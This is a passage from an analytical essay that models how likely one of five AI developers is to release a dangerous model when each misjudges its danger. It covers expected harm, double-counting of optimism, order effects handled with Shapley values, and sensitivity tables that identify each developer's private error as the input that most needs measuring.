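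### From probability to expected harm

If nobody can undo the release, as with published weights, the expected harm is 0.67. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, and withdrawing it succeeds 90% of the time, but only after a tenth of the harm is done, the factor for reversible steps is 0.19, which lowers the expected harm to 0.13.

That figure is too low if several developers have released models and one remaining model is enough to do the full harm. When at least one developer releases a model, an average of 1.8 do, and the average is 3.1 when the test misses the danger. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of withdrawing its model, all the released models are withdrawn in only 83% of the cases where at least one was released. The expected harm is then 0.17. The shared error therefore makes a release slightly less likely but harder to undo.

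### If the choice were how far to go

If the five were choosing how far to scale their models, the table would have to give an average overshoot and an expected loss instead of a probability. A private stake would make B, D and E scale beyond the level they think best, instead of lowering a threshold.

The shared error wouldn't change the average overshoot, but it would make the frontier vary more, which would raise the expected squared loss. Developer E would probably still matter most because its estimates vary most, unless it lacked the compute to reach the level it chose.

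### Where the inputs come from

Nobody has measured σ, the thresholds or the reliability of the test in this case, and anyone applying the model to real developers would have to guess many of these values too. Even an input with a source can be uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries competing to build superintelligence, assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe based on expert surveys. The figures it cites include a median of about 5% for human extinction and a cumulative 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. These figures measure different things, so choosing 15% takes judgment, and the paper notes that the surveys are subject to significant model uncertainty.

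Invented inputs also leave room for wishful thinking. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) warns that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the result is more desirable. A company that wants to release a model could lower the answer here from 67% to 43% by halving every developer's σ. Anyone using the method should therefore write down the inputs, with a range for each, before calculating the result.

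### Counting optimism twice

Optimism and a private stake lead to the same behaviour, so an analyst filling in the table can easily count one tendency twice. Suppose B, D and E have released models too readily in the past, by an amount equivalent to a threshold of −0.5. If the analyst enters that as a private stake and then adds an optimistic bias of 0.5 for the same three developers, the estimated chance of a release rises from 67% to 84% only because the tendency was counted twice.

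Researchers who study big construction projects have the same difficulty with cost estimates, which can be too low because planners deceive themselves or because they deceive others to get funding. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) describes the two explanations as complementary but often hard to separate. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that in big strategic projects the bias comes mainly from deliberate misrepresentation, although ordinary optimism is probably present too. A frontier model is a big strategic project, but that explanation concerns claims made to win approval, and a company deciding for itself has nobody to persuade. For predicting a release, it is safest to enter one combined figure and divide it between stake and optimism only when choosing a remedy.

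### The order of the stages

The effect of unequal accuracy depends on when it is added to the simple model. It accounts for only 0.6 of a percentage point in the first table, but lowers the chance by 5.2 points if private stakes are added first and unequal accuracy second. The final 67% is the same in any order.

Banks have this problem when they explain why a new forecast of loan losses differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces one input at a time and credits it with the resulting change. The credits always add up to the total, but they depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced. One remedy is to average each input's effect over every possible order, which game theorists call the Shapley value. With three departures, there are six orders.

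| Departure | Effect in the order used above | Range over all six orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | −4.2 | −6.3 to −0.3 | −4.1 |
| Unequal accuracy | −0.6 | −5.2 to −0.6 | −3.7 |
| Private stakes | +13.8 | +13.8 to +18.8 | +16.6 |

On average, unequal accuracy matters almost as much as the shared error. Private stakes have the largest effect whatever order the table uses.

The differences between orders can be large in other fields too. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, ran a climate model with fourteen factors, such as carbon dioxide and methane, switched on in every combination. The factors produced 141 degree-years of warming beyond 2°C (the excess temperature added up over the years) when all were on together, but only 109 when switched on one at a time. This is because several factors that stay below 2°C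 alone can exceed it together.

Mei and Lin point out that averaging requires every intermediate combination to make sense. If a developer is badly informed because it spends its money on racing, a version of E with the private stake but good information may not be a possible company. They recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as a single input.

### Decisions at different times

The table assumes that each developer decides once, without knowing what the others have decided. They can decide on different days because, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* notes, timing in game theory is about what each actor knows when it chooses.

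If E decides last and knows that the other four have refused, it has good reason to reconsider. It would still go ahead just over a third of the time under the rule in the table. If it treated the four refusals as decisive, the overall chance of a release would be 48%, the same as if E couldn't act at all.

Reconsidering can also make things worse. If nobody releases a model and all five decide again a month later, with new private errors but the same flawed test, the chance of a release by the end of the second round is 86%.

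Models in which players choose when to act can't simply replace the table. Tan, for instance, leaves to future research races between more than two players and cases where players would suffer unequal losses from a catastrophe. For a real decision, it is probably better to list who will know what at each date and calculate each round separately.

### The input that most needs measuring

The variations so far mostly change one input at a time. This method misses joint effects, which matter a great deal here. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs it leaves over 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found that researchers still rely heavily on it when valuing the freedom to delay or abandon an investment.

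The next table halves or doubles three inputs together: every developer's private σ, the private stakes of B, D and E, and the size of the shared error.

| Private σ | Private stakes | Shared error halved | Shared error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | Halved | 33% | 29% |
| Halved | Doubled | 82% | 55% |
| Doubled | Halved | 83% | 76% |
| Doubled | Doubled | 92% | 87% |

Going from halved to doubled stakes raises the chance of a release by 49 percentage points when the private errors and the shared error are small. When the private errors are large, it adds only about 10 points, because at least one developer will probably misjudge the release anyway.

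Saltelli and colleagues use the term "factor prioritisation" for finding the input that contributes most to the uncertainty in a result, so that researchers know where to collect more information. Across the eight combinations, the private σ alone accounts for 56% of the variance, the private stakes for 26% and the shared error for 5%. The remaining 13% comes from their joint effects. These shares would change with different ranges, and Kozlova and Yeomans warn that a few scenarios explore only a small part of what is possible. Still, if the developers act separately, their private σ is the input that most needs measuring. (V\* has an even larger effect, but if anyone could measure it beforehand, the developers would have nothing to misjudge.)

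The result is about as sensitive to D's accuracy as to E's, so measuring E's alone isn't enough. Halving or doubling E's σ alone gives results between 60% and 70%, and doing the same to D's gives results between 60% and 72%. E is the most dangerous developer, but its judgment is already so poor that making it worse raises the result only slightly.

If the developers decide together by averaging their honest estimates, the shared error matters most. Halving or doubling it moves the chance of a mistake between 4% and 20%, compared with 10% to 19% when the private errors are halved or doubled.

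Before each release, every developer could record checkable predictions, such as how long a safeguard will withstand outside attackers. The part of the misses common to all five would help measure the shared error, and the spread around it would help measure each developer's private σ. A developer that predicts such things well could still misjudge the total effect of a release, so the records would give a rough guide to σ and probably a lower limit.
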